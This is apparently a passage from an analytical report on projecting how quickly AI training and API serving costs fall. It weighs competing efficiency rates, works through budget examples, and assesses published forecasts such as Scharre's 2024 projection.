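The alternative is to multiply a software rate by a chip rate. The eight-month halving found by Ho and colleagues has an uncertainty interval and counts only operations, so it can be combined with a chip rate, but its data end in 2023. Patel and Han's experiments reach 2025 but cover only small runs. Together they support a software rate of 1.5- to 3-fold a year, with the direct measurements in the lower half of that range. For chips, 1.49× is acceptable for a company that buys them, though a cautious buyer would use 1.3× because so much of the recent gain came from a single chip generation.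 A company that rents chips should assume a lower rate.

The 5- to 10-fold range in *The Price of Progress* is the best one for projecting a serving bill because it accounts for the number of tokens used, covers 20 months and has an uncertainty interval. The 4.7-fold rate for two-year-old capability levels is close to the lower end of that range. Both rates apply to a buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model.

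Zhu's hedonic rate suits spending spread over many models, or a buyer who doesn't shop around. It varies a little with the workload, and is a fall of about 43% a year for ten input tokens per output token and about 36% for equal numbers of each. A company that has tied its product to one model should use the matched-model rate of 7%.

| Budget line | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run, with access to better chips | 2× | 2.5–3× | 4.5× |
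| Final run on the same chips | 1.5× | 2× | 3× |
| API bill, cheapest adequate model | 2.4× | 5× | 11.5× |
| API bill spread over many models | 1.1× | 1.67× | 2.4× |
| API bill, one fixed model | 1× | 1.07× | |

#### Usable only as a bound or a check

The 13-fold average is an upper bound on how fast costs fall for most serving budgets, because it includes newly reached capability levels and one summer's price cuts raised it. The coding tests, at 31- to 33-fold, give a looser upper bound because every series starts when a model first reaches a score.

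For training, Amodei's 4-fold rate is an upper bound that may already include gains from better chips. The composite-score studies have central values between 6 and 57, but their ranges run from 1 or 2 up to 50 or 200, so they mainly show that costs could be falling slowly. The whole-programme rate of 2.0 to 2.2 depends on one pair of models, but it is the best available lower bound for a budget that includes staff and experiments.

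The FrontierMath pair and the 4.5-fold fall in the token price at GPT-4's level can both serve as checks on the 5-fold serving rate, but neither is reliable alone. The FrontierMath figure spans only eight months, and the 4.5-fold figure averages a steep fall and a flat stretch, so it matches neither. The OECD's index and the one by Bontadini and colleagues roughly support Zhu's range, though their quality measures are weaker.

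#### Unusable

The 900-fold rate is based on only four models over eight months, and the 100-fold rate for ARC-AGI-1 also covers only eight months. The data behind Appenzeller's 10-fold rule and the AI Index figure end in 2024, before prices at GPT-4's level stalled, and the data behind Epoch AI's 2025 median of 50-fold end at about the same point. Du's tiers follow a price class, so they don't hold capability fixed, and the AlexNet studies concern image recognition.

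OpenAI's loss record shouldn't go into a cost projection either, because OpenAI hasn't published the compute used for each model. But Cotra and colleagues found an acceleration in that record, which is a reason to suspect that older software rates are too slow for 2027.

### A $100 million training run, three years later

Suppose a company spent $100 million on a final run and wants to know what an equally capable model will cost to train in three years.

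| Rate | Calculation | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5×, from retraining GPT-2 | $100 million ÷ 2.5³ | $6.4 million |
| 3×, software alone | $100 million ÷ 3³ | $3.7 million |
| 3× for software and 1.49× for chips | $100 million ÷ (3 × 1.49)³ | $1.1 million |

The first row already includes the gain from better chips, since it compares one rental bill with another. Multiplying 2.5 by 1.49 would count that gain twice and give $1.9 million, less than a third of the correct result. The second row is for a developer who gets no benefit from better chips, perhaps because export controls block access to them or rents have risen.

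The rates in the first and third rows are both presented as including everything, yet they differ almost sixfold. Later GPT-4-level models provide a rough test of the rates. The next table starts from GPT-4's estimated rental cost of $80 million and applies each rate up to the month of the later model's release.

| Model | Months after GPT-4 | Expected at 2.5× | Expected at 3 × 1.49 | Estimated bill |
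|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16 | $23.6 million | $10.9 million | $61.7 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21 | $16.1 million | $5.8 million | $5.6 million |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29 | $8.7 million | $2.1 million | $4.2 million |
| Trinity Large | 34 | $6.0 million | $1.1 million | $8.1 million |

The faster rate fits DeepSeek-V3 almost exactly but predicts costs that are too low for the other models. The 2.5-fold rate is too high for two models and too low for two. Most of these models are better than GPT-4, so their bills somewhat overstate the cost of matching it, but the results still favour $6.4 million as the working figure. If costs fall only 2-fold a year, the bill would be $12.5 million, so it is sensible to keep that much available.

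None of this covers experiments. If the final run uses 10% to 23% of research and development compute, as Denain and Wu's data from three companies suggest, a $6.4 million run implies a total research and development compute budget of $28 million to $64 million.

### A $10 million serving bill, two years later

Suppose a company pays $10 million a year for API calls and will keep needing the same number of tasks done at the same quality.

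| Yearly fall | What the company does | Bill after one year | Bill after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | Keeps the same model | $9.3 million | $8.7 million |
| 40% | Follows the market average | $6.0 million | $3.6 million |
| 5× | Moves to the cheapest adequate model | $2.0 million | $0.4 million |
| 13× | Does the same, for a mix of old and new exam levels | $0.8 million | $59,000 |

For a company willing to switch models, the best central estimate is $0.4 million. The interval for GPQA Diamond in *The Price of Progress* gives $1.7 million at the slow end and $76,000 at the fast end. A $59,000 bill might well be smaller than the cost of testing replacement models.

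Even the slow end of the range can be too optimistic. The price of GPT-4-level tokens stalled in early 2025, so a company already using the cheapest model then would have saved nothing over the next 19 months, unless gpt-oss-120b was good enough for its work. A buyer still using an expensive older model can save much more, but most of that saving is available today from a single switch, so a projection shouldn't count it again as a yearly fall.

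### A capability that nobody has reached

A fixed-level rate compares the cost of the same capability at two different times, so projecting a future cost from it requires a known starting cost. Suppose a company wants an AI that can run a pharmaceutical laboratory unaided, and no such system exists. If training costs fall 3-fold a year, then two years after somebody builds the first one, an equally good one will cost a ninth as much to train. That is $111 million if the first one costs $1 billion and $1.1 billion if it costs $10 billion. The company can't use the rate to estimate the starting cost or to judge whether anybody will build the system.

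Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, use a curve of performance against investment to explain the problem. Better chips and algorithms shift the curve so that a given performance takes less money (the access effect) and a given sum buys more performance (the performance effect). A fixed-level rate measures how fast the curve moves left at one level of performance. To estimate the cost of a new level, a forecaster needs the shape of the curve beyond its last known point.

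Pilz and colleagues note that some abilities, such as three-digit addition, improved sharply after a small increase in compute. In other cases, more investment may barely improve an AI model's usefulness. Their model also implies that the largest investors usually reach a new capability first, because the same improvements that help smaller investors also raise what the largest ones can do.

A company that wants to match next year's best model should therefore start from the growth in frontier costs. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, and *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running the best models on its exams rose 3- to 18-fold a year. But these figures reflect what companies chose to spend, so they don't show how much a particular new ability will cost.

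### Published projections and the rates they used

*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, assumes that the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every 8.4 months. Scharre took this rate from an early version of the study by Ho and colleagues, and added a doubling of chip performance per dollar every 2.1 years. The compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 a year and the price of compute by a factor of 1.4, so the cost falls by a factor of about 3.7. The projection starts from $50 million for GPT-4 in 2022, when OpenAI finished training it, and falls to $4 million for an equivalent model in 2024 and $250,000 in 2026.

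This rate passes most of the tests for a short projection. Both parts have intervals, and the parts don't count the same gains twice, because the software part counts only operations. The 2024 figure was close to the $5.6 million that DeepSeek-V3 cost that December. The 2026 figure looks too low. The better-supported GPT-4-level runs of 2025 and early 2026 cost $4.2 million and $8.1 million, and even gpt-oss-20b, which may not match GPT-4, cost about $420,000. Scharre's method gives $1.5 million for 2026 if both parts are at the slow end of their intervals.

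The same rates are harder to trust in longer projections. Scharre expects costs to fall roughly 1,000-fold in five years, while the central rates give 740-fold and the slow ends give only 80-fold. After eight years, the central rates would put a GPT-4-level training run at about $1,300, which is hard to believe.

Scharre also mentions two ways the software rate could slow. Researchers may be finding better methods partly because growing compute lets them test ideas quickly, so slower compute growth could slow the software rate too. Leading companies have also begun to keep their methods secret. A company that does this could keep improving while its followers' costs fall more slowly.

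The projection fails the fifth test when it starts from models that did not yet exist. It assumes a frontier run will cost $1.5 billion in 2026 and an equivalent run will cost $30 million in 2029. If the 2026 run cost $500 million instead, the 2029 figure would drop to about $10 million. Scharre points out that an error in the starting cost carries through unchanged, while an error in the growth rate compounds.

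Earlier forecasters assumed much slower software progress. According to Scharre, Ajeya Cotra assumed in 2020 that algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years, and Marius Hobbhahn assumed a doubling time of 1.3 to 1.6 years in 2022. Cotra chose a slower rate than the one for image recognition, where researchers had quick feedback from an established test. Over ten years, Cotra's assumption gives a 10- to 32-fold saving, Patel and Han's 1.9-fold a year gives about 600-fold, and Scharre's assumption gives about 20,000-fold. Cotra's rate of 1.3- to 1.4-fold a year is slightly below the 1.5-fold measured for GPT-2, so it can serve as a lower bound. Hobbhahn's 1.5- to 1.7-fold is closer to the direct measurements, but those measurements come from small models.

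Pilz and colleagues' argument holds as long as costs fall, whatever the rate. They cite chips that double in performance per dollar about every two years and image-recognition compute that halves every nine months. Multiplied together, these give a 3.6-fold fall in cost per year, but that figure can't be used for a language-model budget because part of it comes from image recognition. Their GPT-3 example is more relevant. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic reported matching it for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year. That rate is within the range for GPT-4-level runs, though it depends on one company's account of its own model.
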